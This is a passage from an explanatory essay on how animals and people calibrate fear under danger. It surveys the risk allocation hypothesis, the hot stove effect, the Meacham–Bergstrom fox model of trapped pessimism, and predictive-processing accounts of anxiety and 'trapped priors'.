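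A third complication is death from unavoidable causes, such as disease. Hiding then carries its own risk, because it delays reproduction and the animal may die first. When predators are very rare, a moderately strong signal is still probably a false alarm, and it isn't worth losing time over. As predators become somewhat more common, the same signal is more likely to be real, so the threshold should fall, in line with the standard theory. When they are very common, the animal can't keep fleeing, and the threshold should rise again. The best threshold is therefore U-shaped when plotted against the chance of danger. The curves that Trimmer and colleagues plot assume a background death rate of at least 50% per time step and an animal that needs only three units, so they illustrate the shape but don't describe a likely animal. Separate algebra for one simple case shows that the U-shape holds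 at any background death rate above zero.

The reversal appears whether an animal has to reach a target weight, survive a fixed period (like a small bird in winter), or cross dangerous ground to reach a particular place. In all these cases, a higher chance of danger makes the present riskier and the future worse.

### Rationing caution between safe and dangerous times

Ecologists had already reached a similar conclusion without signal detection theory. In *Temporal variation in danger drives antipredator behavior*, Lima and Bednekoff (1999) proposed the *risk allocation hypothesis*. They considered an animal that alternates between periods of high and low risk and has to divide its feeding and caution between them.

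Suppose an animal needs to feed for six hours of a twelve-hour day. If predators are nearby for two hours of the day, it can hide for both and feed during the other ten. If predators are nearby for ten hours, only two hours are safe, so it has to do the other four hours of feeding while predators are near.

The hypothesis predicts that as dangerous periods become more frequent or longer, an animal should be less cautious in both dangerous and safe periods, especially the safe ones. If dangerous periods become more deadly compared with safe ones, the animal should shift its feeding to the safe periods and be more cautious in the dangerous ones. Caution should therefore be greatest when danger is severe, brief and rare. Lima and Bednekoff warned that many experiments create these conditions by keeping animals in safety and then briefly exposing them to risk. Such experiments probably overestimate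 how cautious animals are in the wild.

### What happened when ecologists tested it

The results are mixed. Trimmer and colleagues cite as support a 2006 experiment on young convict cichlids, a freshwater fish. Grant Brown and colleagues exposed some of the fish to frequent risk and others to infrequent risk, then tested them with various concentrations of alarm cue, a chemical that escapes from the skin of injured fish. The fish with a history of frequent risk reacted less intensely. But when Brown's group described the result again in *Provenance and threat-sensitive predator avoidance patterns in wild-caught Trinidadian guppies* (Brown, Macnaughton and colleagues, 2009), they added that these same fish also began to react at considerably weaker concentrations. Risk allocation predicts the milder response, but the lower threshold is the opposite of what the reserves model predicts.

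The guppies in the later paper came from two stretches of the same river. Several predators eat adult guppies in the lower stretch, but those above a waterfall eat only small, young ones. Guppies from the dangerous stretch reacted more strongly to the most concentrated alarm cue, and their reaction weakened in proportion as the researchers diluted it. Guppies from the safer stretch did not adjust their reaction to the cue's concentration. Generations of danger seem to have made the fish better at matching their response to the evidence of danger, rather than simply bolder.

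The clearest failure of the risk allocation hypothesis comes from tadpoles. In *A test of the risk allocation hypothesis*, Van Buskirk, Müller and colleagues (2002) moved pool frog tadpoles between tubs with and without caged dragonfly larvae, which eat tadpoles. The tadpoles spent 17%, 50% or 83% of their time near the predators. They were about a fifth less active when predators were present, but those that spent more time in danger were no bolder. Their caution reduced their growth. Tadpoles at risk 83% of the time reached 434 milligrams on average, compared with 568 for undisturbed tadpoles that never met a predator. Van Buskirk and colleagues rejected the hypothesis for this species, but noted that even the most threatened tadpoles could find enough food without taking more risks. They expect risk allocation in animals that need most of their time to feed, such as some desert rodents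 and insect-eating birds.

Food may also explain some of the mixed results in experiments on snails. For *Risk allocation in a freshwater gastropod*, Meuthen (2025) raised pond snails for 28 days with regular doses of either alarm cue from crushed snails or plain water, then gave each group a fresh dose of one or the other. Snails crawl out of the water to escape predators. After a fresh dose of alarm cue, the share out of the water rose from 6.9% to 12.5% among snails raised in safety, but stayed at about 10% among those raised with the cue. This fits risk allocation, but the difference between the groups was much the same when the fresh dose was only water. Meuthen suggests that opening the tank may itself have alarmed the snails. They also had as much food as they could eat, so they had little need to be bold. Other researchers had earlier found partial support for the hypothesis in dog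 whelks, which are marine snails, but only when the animals were starving.

Weaker responses can also have a simpler cause. An animal that keeps meeting a predator's smell without ever being attacked may just stop reacting to it, which biologists call *habituation*. Fernández-Juricic and Rodriguez-Prieto (2010), in *Risk Allocation in Anti-Predator Behavior*, describe two ways to deal with this problem. One is to test animals with a threat they have never met. Researchers approached blackbirds on foot and with a radio-controlled vehicle in city parks with different patterns of human visitors, and concluded that habituation and risk allocation both contributed to the birds' boldness. The other is to study predators that really do kill. For example, habituation is unlikely to explain an earlier finding by Scott Creel and colleagues, cited in *Dynamic Risk From Mexican Wolves and Mountain Lions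 Influences Elk Foraging Behavior*, that elk were more vigilant where the risk from wolves was lower but more variable than where it was higher and steadier.

Ferrari, Sih and Chivers (2009), in *The paradox of risk allocation*, reviewed the existing tests of the hypothesis and found only mixed support, with better results when the animals had more time to learn how often danger came. This makes sense, since an animal can't adjust its caution to a pattern it hasn't noticed. But the need to learn the pattern also limits how widely the hypothesis applies. Beauchamp and Ruxton (2011), in *A reassessment of the predation risk allocation hypothesis*, argue that many animals may be unable to track changes in risk well enough to respond in the best way.

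Research on how animals respond to unfamiliar things gives the strongest reason to doubt that constant danger makes them bolder in general. According to *A neuro‐behavioural model of neophobia*, animals from risky habitats typically show more *neophobia*, or fear of novelty. *Living in a risky world* describes an experiment in which fish and amphibian larvae were exposed to alarm cues several times a day for four days. Afterwards they responded fearfully to any new chemical, while animals from low-risk conditions did not. *Background predation risk induces anxiety-like behaviour and predator neophobia in zebrafish* (Thapa, Salahinejad and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect. Lasting danger can apparently weaken an animal's response to a familiar cue while widening the range of things it fears. The reserves model can't represent this because it has only one kind of signal.

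The evidence that need can force animals to take risks seems fairly good, at least for hungry animals that have had time to learn the pattern of danger. The more specific prediction about thresholds has much less support. Most of these experiments measured how strongly animals reacted, often when food was plentiful, and the cichlids' lower threshold is the opposite of what was predicted.

### Boldness under lasting threat

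Researchers sometimes use behaviour to judge how endangered a captive animal feels. Under the standard theory, an animal that startles more at an ambiguous signal expects more danger. Trimmer and colleagues argue that the reverse may be true, because an animal that feels constantly endangered can't keep reacting. This seems less convincing for captive animals that get regular meals, since hiding hardly reduces their energy reserves. Still, boldness alone is poor evidence that an animal feels safe.

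The same caution applies to people. Suppose a family in a town under shelling has to fetch water from a public tap. If the sirens sound once a month, the family can stay in the shelter until the danger has passed. If they sound every few hours for a year, a family without stored water will have to go out during some of the alarms. A neighbour who saw them at the tap might think they no longer believed in the danger, when they had gone out because they needed water. Similarly, a hospital can easily close a ward whenever staff suspect an infection if suspicions are rare, but in a long epidemic the patients it turns away will still need treatment next week, when the risk is just as high.

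The shelling is just as deadly when the family has good reason to go out. Even with the best possible threshold, the animal in the model does worse when predators are common. At 5% danger, an animal with five units has a 98.9% chance of gaining a sixth before it starves or a predator kills it. At 20% danger, the chance is 92.6%. People who can wait, such as a family with a full water tank or one that expects a ceasefire on Friday, still have good reason to stay in the shelter. Delivering water would probably do more than a louder siren to reduce the risks the family takes.

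The animal in the model knows exactly how common predators are, but real animals and people have to find out. Those with enough reserves to stay in hiding may never learn that the danger has gone.

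## The case that careful learners get stuck in false fear

Someone who trusts dogs too much keeps patting them, and she learns her mistake when one eventually snaps at her. As long as the woman who was bitten avoids dogs, she has no encounters that could correct her fear. Mistaken fear should therefore last longer than mistaken trust, even if people start out making both mistakes equally often.

Denrell and March (2001) called this asymmetry the *hot stove effect* in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never do so again, but will never sit on a cold one either. They argued that people and organisations can seem to dislike risk and novelty when they are only repeating what worked and dropping what failed. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a later review, describes a diner who has a bad meal at a good restaurant, stays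 away and keeps her low opinion of it, whereas after a good meal at a bad restaurant she goes back and learns that it is bad.

Denrell and March also found that the bias shrinks when learners adapt slowly, imprecisely or with an unreliable memory. A diner who forgets the bad meal will give the restaurant another chance, but she will also keep going back to restaurants that really are bad.

### Sampling less is enough

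Avoidance is seldom complete. The woman who was bitten still meets a few dogs, at work or on the stairs. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that the bias survives even when a bad impression makes the learner sample less rather than stop.

In his example, a learner tries something whose payoffs vary around an average of zero, with a standard deviation of 1. She samples it twice. If the average so far is positive, she samples it ten more times, and if it is negative, only once more. Her final estimate is the average of all her samples. Across many learners, these estimates average −0.141 instead of zero, and 58.7% of them are below zero.

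This happens because later samples dilute a good start more than a bad one. If the first two payoffs average +1, ten more averaging zero bring the overall average down to 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, a single further payoff of zero raises the average only to −2/3, or about −0.67.

This learner treats an average of three payoffs as seriously as an average of twelve. A *Bayesian* learner, who revises beliefs by Bayes' rule, would give less weight to the smaller sample. Denrell considers Bayesian learners who each face a different option and know that the options' true values are spread evenly around zero. He proves that their beliefs are correct on average, yet most of them end up believing that their own option is worth less than zero. The share was 53.4% when the variance of single payoffs equalled the variance of the options' true values, and 57.7% when it was five times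 as large. The average balances because the pessimists hold mild opinions based on few samples, while the optimists have taken many samples and so hold stronger opinions.

A majority can therefore slightly underrate something even though none of them reasoned badly. But these majorities are small, and Denrell notes that the bias in averages disappears as learners take more samples. Those who stop sampling altogether can stay badly wrong.

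### The fox and the badgers

In *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience*, Meacham and Bergstrom (2016) describe a learner of this kind. A fox comes across one burrow after another and decides each time whether to dig. Finding a rabbit is worth 1 to the fox, being injured by a badger is worth −1, and walking away is worth 0. Badgers occupy a quarter of the burrows in a good environment and three-quarters in a bad one. The two environments are equally common, and the fox doesn't know which one it lives in. It has a 5% chance of dying between one burrow and the next, for reasons unrelated to badgers, so it can expect to come across about twenty burrows.

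Badgers are three times as common in the bad environment, so each badger triples the odds that the environment is bad. Rabbits are three times as common in the good one, so each rabbit cuts those odds to a third. One unlucky fox might have this history:

| What the fox finds | Odds that the environment is bad | Belief that it is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| Badger | 3 to 1 | 0.75 |
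| Rabbit | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| Badger | 3 to 1 | 0.75 |
| Badger | 9 to 1 | 0.90 |

At a belief of 0.90, it stops digging. It learns nothing from a burrow it leaves alone, so its belief stays there for the rest of its life.

It may seem odd that the fox digs at 0.75. The average payoff from digging is 0.5 in a good environment and −0.5 in a bad one, so at this belief the next burrow is worth 0.25 × 0.5 − 0.75 × 0.5 = −0.25. But the fox also gains information. There is a 37.5% chance of a rabbit, which would bring its belief back to 0.50. A fox at 0.50 can expect to earn 3.67 over the rest of its life if it follows the best rule. Allowing for the 5% chance of dying first, digging at 0.75 is worth

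−0.25 + 0.95 × 0.375 × 3.67 = about 1.06.

If the fox finds a badger instead, it gives up and loses nothing more.

At 0.90, the same calculation gives the opposite result. Digging immediately loses 0.40 on average. The chance of finding a rabbit is only 30%, and finding one would lower the 0.90 only to 0.75, where the fox's prospects are worth 1.06. Digging is then worth −0.40 + 0.95 × 0.30 × 1.06, or about −0.10, so the fox should walk away.

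Meacham and Bergstrom worked out that, after twenty burrows, 11.1% of foxes following this rule in good environments would wrongly believe that their environment was probably bad. In bad environments, only 0.2% would wrongly believe that theirs was probably good. In a good environment, the chance of ever having found one more badger than rabbits is 1/3, so the chance of ever being two ahead is 1/3 × 1/3, or 11.1%. An overconfident fox in a bad environment keeps digging and soon finds enough badgers to correct its belief.

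A fox's belief of 0.90 is justified by what it has seen. In the long run, every surviving fox in a bad environment stops, as does one in nine in a good one, so nine-tenths of the foxes that have stopped are right. The other tenth are badly wrong about their surroundings, but nothing in their experience distinguishes them from the rest.

The smoke detector principle explains why everyone should have many false alarms, but not why a minority have far more than their neighbours. The fox model has an advantage here, because in it luck alone produces that minority. Meacham and Bergstrom compare the trapped foxes to people who decide after a few early failures that they can't sing or are no good at maths, and never try again.

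### Why a bolder rule pays less

The best rule leaves so many foxes too pessimistic that it seems a slightly more optimistic rule should do better. The table shows the lifetime average payoffs for foxes that give up sooner or later than they should, allowing for the risk of death between burrows.

| The fox stops when badgers outnumber rabbits by | Share of foxes in good environments that eventually stop | Payoff in good environments | Payoff in bad environments | Overall average |
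|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 6.97 | −0.91 | 3.03 |
| 2 (best) | 11.1% | 9.08 | −1.75 | 3.67 |
| 3 | 3.7% | 9.72 | −2.50 | 3.61 |
| It never stops | 0% | 10.00 | −10.00 | 0.00 |

A fox that waits for one more badger before giving up is much less likely to get stuck. This raises its payoff by 0.64 in good environments, but lowers it by 0.75 in bad ones, where the fox meets more badgers. The fox can't use the bolder rule only in good environments, because it doesn't know which kind it is in.

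Bergstrom and Meacham (2016) conclude in *Depression and anxiety* that natural selection favours the inherited rule for responding to experience that gives the best average result. Selection cannot remove that rule's failures in unlucky individuals, because any rule without those failures would do worse overall.

This argument is somewhat limited, because the bolder rule reduces the average payoff by less than 2% and natural selection would act against it only weakly. Giving up one badger too soon lowers the payoff about eleven times as much. A fox that isn't sure where to stop should therefore lean towards boldness, the opposite of Nesse's advice for an animal that hears a lion. The two cases differ because the fox loses no more from a badger than it gains from a rabbit.

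The share of trapped foxes also depends on how long they live. If the chance of death between burrows were 1% instead of 5%, a fox could expect to see a hundred burrows, and information would be worth more. The best rule would then be to stop after meeting four more badgers than rabbits, and only 1.2% of foxes in good environments would get stuck. Meacham and Bergstrom report that the general pattern holds across a range of values, but the 11.1% figure applies to a short-lived fox. A person who will meet thousands of dogs has much more reason to keep checking, unless a bite would be far worse for her than a badger is for the fox.

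### Foxes that listen first

Most dangers give some warning, so in Meacham and Bergstrom's fuller model the fox listens at the burrow before it decides. Badgers now occupy a fifth of burrows in both environments, and the harm from meeting one is 19 times the value of a rabbit. The environments differ in how easily a fox can tell the animals apart by sound. Badgers are much louder than rabbits in the good environment (their average loudness differs by four standard deviations), but only somewhat louder in the bad one (two standard deviations).

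On a loudness scale where the average rabbit is at 0, the fox should dig when the sound is quieter than 0.81 if it knows the environment is good, or quieter than 0.11 if it knows the environment is bad. A fox that felt certain a good environment was bad would walk away from about 41% of rabbits instead of about 5%.

After twenty burrows, 8.8% of foxes in good environments wrongly thought theirs was probably bad, and 4.5% of those in bad environments made the opposite mistake. The timid error is still more common, but only by about two to one, compared with more than fifty to one in the simpler model. Foxes in this version can't get stuck forever, because they learn a little from a burrow's noises even when they leave it untouched. The imbalance between the two errors therefore depends on how much a learner can find out from a safe distance.

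Learning from a distance can also mislead. A fox that happens to hear a run of ambiguous noises may conclude that badgers are hard to detect without ever meeting one. Meacham and Bergstrom speculate that such a fox resembles people who feel that the world is unpredictable, while a fox that met a badger in a quiet burrow resembles people with post-traumatic stress disorder. These comparisons are only suggestions, since the model includes nothing that corresponds to flashbacks, panic or distress.

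### When conditions change

The fox's environment never changes, so the fox has no reason to check again. If each environment had a 1% chance of switching to the other kind between burrows, old evidence of danger would become less reliable over time. After the fox had skipped about 23 burrows, its belief would fall from 0.90 back to 0.75, where the original fox would dig.

Trimmer, Higginson and colleagues had already built a model of this kind to study depression, in *Adaptive learning can result in a failure to profit from good conditions* (2015). At each step, an individual either rests, which is worth 0, or tries something, which gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. Trying succeeds 80% of the time in good conditions and 20% in bad ones. Conditions have either a 40% or a 1% chance of switching at each step, and the individual has to work out both whether they are good or bad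 and how often they switch.

In the long run, 91% of individuals were trying when conditions were good and unlikely to change soon. The other 9% were resting, although they would have gained by trying. Most of those resting had entered good conditions only recently, and nearly everyone eventually started trying if those conditions lasted. Excessive caution here mostly delayed trying rather than preventing it permanently.

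The errors also don't clearly lean toward false fear, as they do in the simple fox model. When conditions were bad and unlikely to change, 18% of individuals were still trying, twice the share that were wrongly resting when conditions were good and unlikely to change. Some of these attempts were deliberate checks rather than mistaken optimism, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that the extreme asymmetry in the fox model depends on conditions staying the same.

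In the model, a long run of success can also make an individual give up for longer once it starts to fail. After twenty successes in a row, an individual concludes that conditions seldom change. After a few failures it then infers that a long bad spell has begun, and it rests for a long time. If it has only five successes before the failures, it concludes that conditions change often and tries again sooner. This result depends on good and bad spells lasting equally long. If good spells usually lasted longer, a long run of success might make an individual slower to give up.

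Trimmer and colleagues don't claim to explain depression in general. They set aside the melancholic form, in which people slow down physically, and note that their results may fit *learned helplessness*, in which repeated failure stops an animal from trying, better than they fit low mood. Bergstrom and Meacham add that clinical depression and anxiety can be far more intense and prolonged than anything healthy people feel. They suspect that this is partly due to vicious circles, such as when low mood leads to poor work, which deepens the low mood. The fox model leaves out such circles, because fearing badgers doesn't make a fox meet more of them.

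### Fast learners and needless avoidance

The learners in the models so far make the best possible use of their experience. Goumas, Boogert and colleagues (2022), in *Predator or provider?*, simulated animals that learn by a simpler rule, close to Rescorla-Wagner. Each animal repeatedly meets people. Some feed it, some ignore it and some harm it. The animal can't tell them apart, and it learns only when it stays.

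An animal begins with a 50% chance of avoiding the next person it comes across. After one harmful meeting, that chance rises to 55% for a slow learner with a learning rate of 0.1, and to 95% for a fast learner with a rate of 0.9. A second harmful meeting raises the fast learner's chance to 99.5%, so on average the next person it stays for will be the 200th it comes across. One pleasant meeting would undo most of its fear, but it is unlikely to have one soon because it avoids almost everyone.

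Fast learners did well where most people were dangerous or where everyone behaved alike. Where kind people outnumbered dangerous ones, fast learners avoided people far more than they should have and lost food. In one simulation, the share of dangerous people fell from 80% to 20% halfway through. Slow learners adjusted, while fast learners went on avoiding nearly everyone.

Some evidence suggests that anxious people learn in this way. *Directed exploration is elevated in affective disorders* cites findings that people with anxiety disorders have higher learning rates in general, and that both anxiety and depression are associated with faster learning from punishment. Its own result fits less well, because people with these disorders did more *directed exploration*, meaning that they more often chose an option because they knew little about it. This doesn't rule out the hot stove effect, which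 requires only that a person avoid the thing she fears. But it counts against the simpler idea that anxious people get stuck because they are unwilling to explore anything.

Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *The road not taken*. They asked people to draw balls from two bags with identical contents. During the first sixteen draws, the experimenters showed one bag twelve times and the other four, which tends to create a false impression that one bag is better. Participants then chose for themselves. The experimenters found no lasting bias when a good draw earned money and a bad one earned nothing. But when a bad draw lost money and a good one avoided the loss, they found signs that the false impression lasted, both in people's choices and in their estimates of the odds.

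The bags were equally good, so the bias did participants no harm and they had little reason to correct it. The two settings were also tested in separate experiments. Still, the result suggests that the hot stove effect may be stronger when people are trying to avoid something unpleasant. Vanlooy and colleagues suggest this may be because people readily credit their own choice when an expected loss doesn't happen, so they don't suspect that the other bag would have been just as safe.

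### Learning from others

The foxes live alone. If a timid fox could watch a neighbour pull out rabbit after rabbit, it would soon learn that its fear was needless. When Goumas and colleagues let each animal observe one other animal's encounter at every step, even the fast learners quickly lost their needless fear after the danger had fallen. However, they assumed that animals learn as much from watching an encounter as from having one, which probably overstates the effect of watching.

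It is less obvious that watching helps when the learner can see only what others choose and not how they fare. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier (2022), in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, studied this case with a safe option that always paid 1 and a risky one that paid 1.5 on average. Denrell had earlier shown that a lone learner will come to prefer the safe option in this task if

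learning rate × (*β* + 1) > 2,

where *β* measures how strictly the learner picks whatever currently seems best. A learner with *β* = 0 chooses at random. At a learning rate of 0.3, the learner gets stuck if *β* is above about 5.7, and at a rate of 0.9 it gets stuck if *β* is above about 1.2. Fast learning and reluctance to experiment therefore both add to the problem.

In the simulations, moderate copying helped, even though most of the people available to copy were too cautious. A disappointed learner who sometimes copied others went back to the risky option more often than she would have alone, and some of these visits turned out well. As more people moved to the risky option, copying led still more to try it. With very strong conformity, though, a group could settle on either option, depending on where most of its members began.

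The experimenters then ran similar tasks online with 585 people, 400 of them in groups. People who gave more weight to others' choices took more risks, as the model predicted. But the average weight was only about a tenth, and most participants still avoided the risky option when it was the better one. Seeing others' choices seems to weaken the hot stove effect but not remove it.

Copying can also create false pessimism. In *Pessimism Traps and Algorithmic Interventions*, Blum, Diana and colleagues (2024) study communities that give up on ambitious goals, but their model also applies to a village choosing between an old park and a new one. Suppose the new park is better. Villagers choose one after another, and each has a private hunch that is right 75% of the time. They see where earlier villagers went, but not whether they enjoyed it. Once the old park is two choices ahead, the next villager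 will go there whatever her own hunch, and so will everyone after her. One village in ten would get stuck at the old park, although nobody in it had reasoned badly.

### When early losses cannot be made good

The badgers in the fox model hurt foxes but never kill them. The case for exploring depends on this, because a fox must be able to recover from its losses and enjoy what it discovers. If badgers were deadly, an overconfident fox would die instead of learning from its mistake. Where deadly harm is also rare, a bold learner may get no warning at all.

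Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, studied the trade-off between exploring and staying safe using a simulated learner that had to find a reward in a maze while avoiding painful squares. The learner had an ordinary system for learning which moves led to the reward and a separate fear system that pushed it away from places where it had been hurt. Moderate, constant fear reduced its pain but made it slower to find the reward. Very strong constant fear made it do worse on both counts, because it wandered for so long that it got hurt anyway.

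The best compromise was fear that began strong and weakened as the learner grew more certain of its surroundings. It kept the learner almost as safe as the safest constant level of fear did, and the learner found the reward much faster. The experimenters also had 28 volunteers approach or withdraw from virtual jellyfish, some of which caused pain. Flexible fear of this kind fitted the volunteers' choices and reaction times, though the experimenters present this as only a basic test.

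Strong early caution therefore makes sense when early injuries might be permanent. But the model measures uncertainty by how surprising recent outcomes have been, so fear can fade only while the learner keeps having experiences. A learner that has withdrawn completely has no recent outcomes, so its caution stays at the level it had reached.

A timid animal may also have stopped exploring for a reason other than misjudging the danger. *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* models animals that inspect a harmless new object and then keep away from it. In this account, inspecting the object lowers the animal's estimate of the threat, but lowers its hope of finding a reward even more. Someone who avoids dogs may likewise have learned that they are fairly safe and still see no reason to go near one.

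### Who could pay for another look

A fox at 0.90 would lose about 0.10 by digging again, so it is right to refuse. But if two foxes in the same environment can watch each other, a rabbit found by one would restore the prospects of both. The fox that digs loses 0.40 on average, while the expected gain for each fox is 0.95 × 0.30 × 1.06, or about 0.30. Their combined gain of 0.60 exceeds the loss, so one of them should dig again, although neither should if it were alone. Each would rather the other did the digging, so they would need some way to share the losses.

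The same reasoning suggests that a group could fund exploration that its members wouldn't undertake alone. A town might fund a trial of a bridge that everyone avoids, or parents might take turns testing a reopened playground. In the village with two parks, a council could pay people to try the new one, but Blum and colleagues show that the amount matters. Suppose that choosing the better park is worth 1 and that the old park has been chosen two more times than the new one. A payment below 0.50 would persuade no one to try the new park. A payment above about 0.93 would send everyone there, including people who expected to dislike it, so onlookers would learn only that the payment was large enough. Between these amounts, only villagers whose own hunch favours the new park would go, so others could learn from their choices. The right amount changes as the choices accumulate.

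Someone who already knows that the danger is small can help with much less loss. The trapped fox would expect to lose 0.40 from one more burrow, but an observer who knew that the environment was good would expect it to gain 0.50. A friend with a placid old dog has this kind of knowledge, and so does a therapist who uses *exposure therapy*, in which a person repeatedly meets a feared but safe thing without avoiding it. Meacham and Bergstrom say their model predicts that such treatment should work.

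The helper needs to know more than the frightened learner. Nine in ten of the foxes that have stopped live among badgers, so a helper who drove all of them back to the burrows would hurt far more foxes than it rescued.

Promises of help can also backfire. In one version of their 2015 model, Trimmer and colleagues sometimes forced individuals to try. Individuals who expected this explored less on their own, since the information would probably come anyway. If they expected to be forced half the time and it never happened, they rested for up to 44 steps between attempts, compared with 13 for those who didn't expect to be forced. Similarly, a person waiting for a friend to bring a gentle dog round may put off meeting dogs herself, and end up worse off if the friend never comes.

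One good experience may not be enough either. In the same model, some individuals went back to resting straight after a forced success because their earlier failures still outweighed it. Those individuals gave the success its proper weight, but a badly frightened person might meet a friendly dog and come away thinking only that it had nearly bitten her.

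## The case that strong fear misreads evidence of safety

Some psychologists and psychiatrists think strong fear changes what a frightened person perceives. On this view, the woman who was bitten could spend an hour with a placid old dog without noticing that it was placid, so the meeting would teach her little or even make her more afraid. If avoidance were all that kept her fear going, the same hour would start to reduce it. There is fair evidence that anxious people learn too little from safe experiences. The idea that a harmless meeting can make someone worse has much less support, and it needs an extra assumption that its supporters have struggled to define precisely.

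### Seeing what one expects

*Better safe than sorry* (Van den Bergh, Brosschot and colleagues, 2020) gives the most detailed account of how fear might weaken learning. It starts from *predictive processing*, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what the senses will deliver. A person's experience is a compromise between the prediction, or *prior*, and the sensory input. Each is weighted by its *precision*, which is 1 divided by its variance, so a sharp expectation outweighs a blurred impression. In the paper's example, you are waiting in a crowded street for Jeff, who is unusually tall. In the dark you will probably mistake any tall stranger for Jeff, but you are less likely to do so on a sunny day.

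If the expectation and the impression both follow bell curves, the compromise is a weighted average:

perceived danger = *w* × expected danger + (1 − *w*) × danger suggested by the senses

The weight *w* is the precision of the expectation divided by the sum of the two precisions. Suppose the woman rates danger from 0 to 10 and expects a 9, but the dog is really a 1. Her expectation has a standard deviation of 1 and her impression of the dog has a standard deviation of 3, so the impression is a ninth as precise and *w* is 0.9. She perceives a danger of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2. If she looked closely enough to halve the standard deviation of her impression, *w* would drop to 0.69 and she would perceive a danger of about 6.5.

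Van den Bergh and colleagues propose that people prone to negative emotions, a trait often called neuroticism, involuntarily take in less detail about anything that might be threatening and quickly categorize it as a threat. This resolves the uncertainty for the moment. But a vague impression is poor evidence against a firm expectation of danger, so the expectation survives even though events keep contradicting it.

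Van den Bergh and colleagues use this idea to connect several things that researchers usually study separately, including abstract worrying, vague memories of one's own life and bodily symptoms without a physical cause. In fear learning, they point out that anxiety-prone people's fear tends to fall more slowly during extinction, or to remain higher at the end of it. These people also respond more to safe cues, and their fear spreads more readily to cues that resemble the dangerous one. Some of this spread seems to come from perception. In a 2016 experiment by Offir Laufer and colleagues, which Van den Bergh's team cites, anxious people's overgeneralised fear reflected a change in how they perceived simple features, rather than a cautious choice made afterwards.

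Expectation can fill in what the senses leave out. *Errors or Adaptations?*, a critical review of predictive processing in psychiatry, describes experiments in which some people who expected to hear the song "White Christmas" reported hearing it in white noise. But a dog asleep on a rug is much less ambiguous than white noise, so expectation should have a weaker effect there.

Researchers who treat emotion as a source of information hold nearly the opposite view, that negative emotions make people process things in *more* detail. Van den Bergh and colleagues reply that most of the research behind this view induced brief sadness in ordinary volunteers and may reveal little about people who feel threatened for years. Their reply is reasonable but doesn't settle the disagreement.

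The title of Van den Bergh and colleagues' paper is also slightly misleading. They use the smoke detector principle to explain why such a trait might have evolved, but that principle justifies a low threshold for responding, and taking in less detail lowers sensitivity. Taking in less detail is worthwhile only if the time it saves is worth more than the information it loses, and they don't measure either.

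### The calm Rottweiler

In *Trapped priors as a basic problem of rationality*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2021) imagines locking someone with a severe dog phobia in a room with a Rottweiler. The dog sits calmly and wags its tail, but the person is so sure that dogs are terrifying that she is terrified anyway. If the dog bounds over to be stroked, she sees a lunge, and if it whines for attention, she hears a growl. She leaves with what feels like one more frightening encounter. Alexander calls such a belief a *trapped prior* because it shapes the experiences that ought to correct it.

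Alexander claims that patients used to come out of such sessions more afraid than they went in. This can be checked against trials of intense and gradual exposure. The claim matters because it goes beyond Van den Bergh and colleagues' evidence. In slow extinction, safe experience still reduces fear, whereas in Alexander's example it makes the fear grow.

Alexander thinks political beliefs can become trapped in the same way. He cites a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment read the same two studies, one favouring each side. Each group rated the study it agreed with as better designed, and both reported feeling surer of their views. However, participants judged for themselves how far their views had moved, which weakens the evidence. People also learn about politics mostly from others' reports, so they may be doubting the source rather than misperceiving the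 evidence.

### Why a strong prior is not enough

Several readers of Alexander's essay objected online that a strong prior can slow learning but can't reverse it. The woman expected a danger of 9 and perceived 8.2, which is far too high but still lower than she expected. If she moves her expectation halfway towards what she perceived, it drops to 8.6. At the next meeting she will perceive slightly less danger again.

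Each meeting removes 5% of the remaining gap between her expectation and the truth. Her expectation falls to 2 after about 40 meetings, while someone who sees the dog accurately and learns at the same rate would need only 3 meetings. If the weight were 0.99 instead of 0.9, she would need over 400. Few people would persist that long, so the fear might look permanent. But as long as the weight is below 1, the perceived danger lies somewhere between the expected danger and the real one, so her expectation has to fall.

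Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Suppose she thinks the odds are 9 to 1 that dogs are dangerous to her, and that a dog is three times as likely to behave calmly if dogs are safe. Seeing a calm dog should then lower the odds to 3 to 1, and her belief from 90% to 75%. If she had started at 99 to 1, her belief would fall only from 99% to 97%. Her prior affects how many percentage points her belief moves, but the direction depends only on whether calm behaviour is more likely if dogs are safe.

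Alexander had encountered this problem a month earlier, in *The precision of sensory evidence* (2021). There he imagined a depressed person who rates events from −10 to 10, expects a date to be a −9 and goes on an average one, worth 0. With two-thirds of the weight on the expectation, the date feels like a −6. That is unpleasant but better than expected, so enough such dates should reduce the pessimism. In the later essay he accepts that any reasonable way of weighing evidence would eventually correct the fear, and says he doesn't know why this fails to happen in life. He also suggests that priors are probably trapped only relative to the amount of evidence an ordinary person comes across, which would mean that trapped priors do change, but very slowly.

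The objection assumes that the woman thinks calm behaviour is a sign of safety. Noor and Yang (2026) study when seemingly irrational updating can be correct Bayesian updating by someone who doesn't take information at face value. Suppose an owner tells her that his dog has never bitten anyone. She believes that 80% of people with dangerous dogs say this, but only 40% of people with safe ones, who seldom feel the need. The reassurance should double her odds of danger, from 9:1 to 18:1. Her reasoning is correct, although she may be quite wrong about dog owners. Her belief about what reassurance means reverses the update, and the strength of her fear plays no part.

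### What could turn a delay into a trap

The most natural repair is to assume that she counts her own panic as part of the harm. Suppose panic adds 1.8 to the 8.2 she already perceives. The meeting then feels like a 10, worse than the 9 she expected, and moving halfway towards it raises her expectation to 9.5. Any panic above 0.8 would raise her expectation, because without panic the meeting would have seemed 0.8 less harmful than she expected. A constant panic of 0.5 would let her expectation fall at first, but it would stop at 6, where the dog seems 0.5 less harmful than expected and the panic makes up the difference. One reader proposed the same repair for Alexander's date. If being depressed makes every evening 3 points worse, the −6 becomes a −9, and the person learns nothing.

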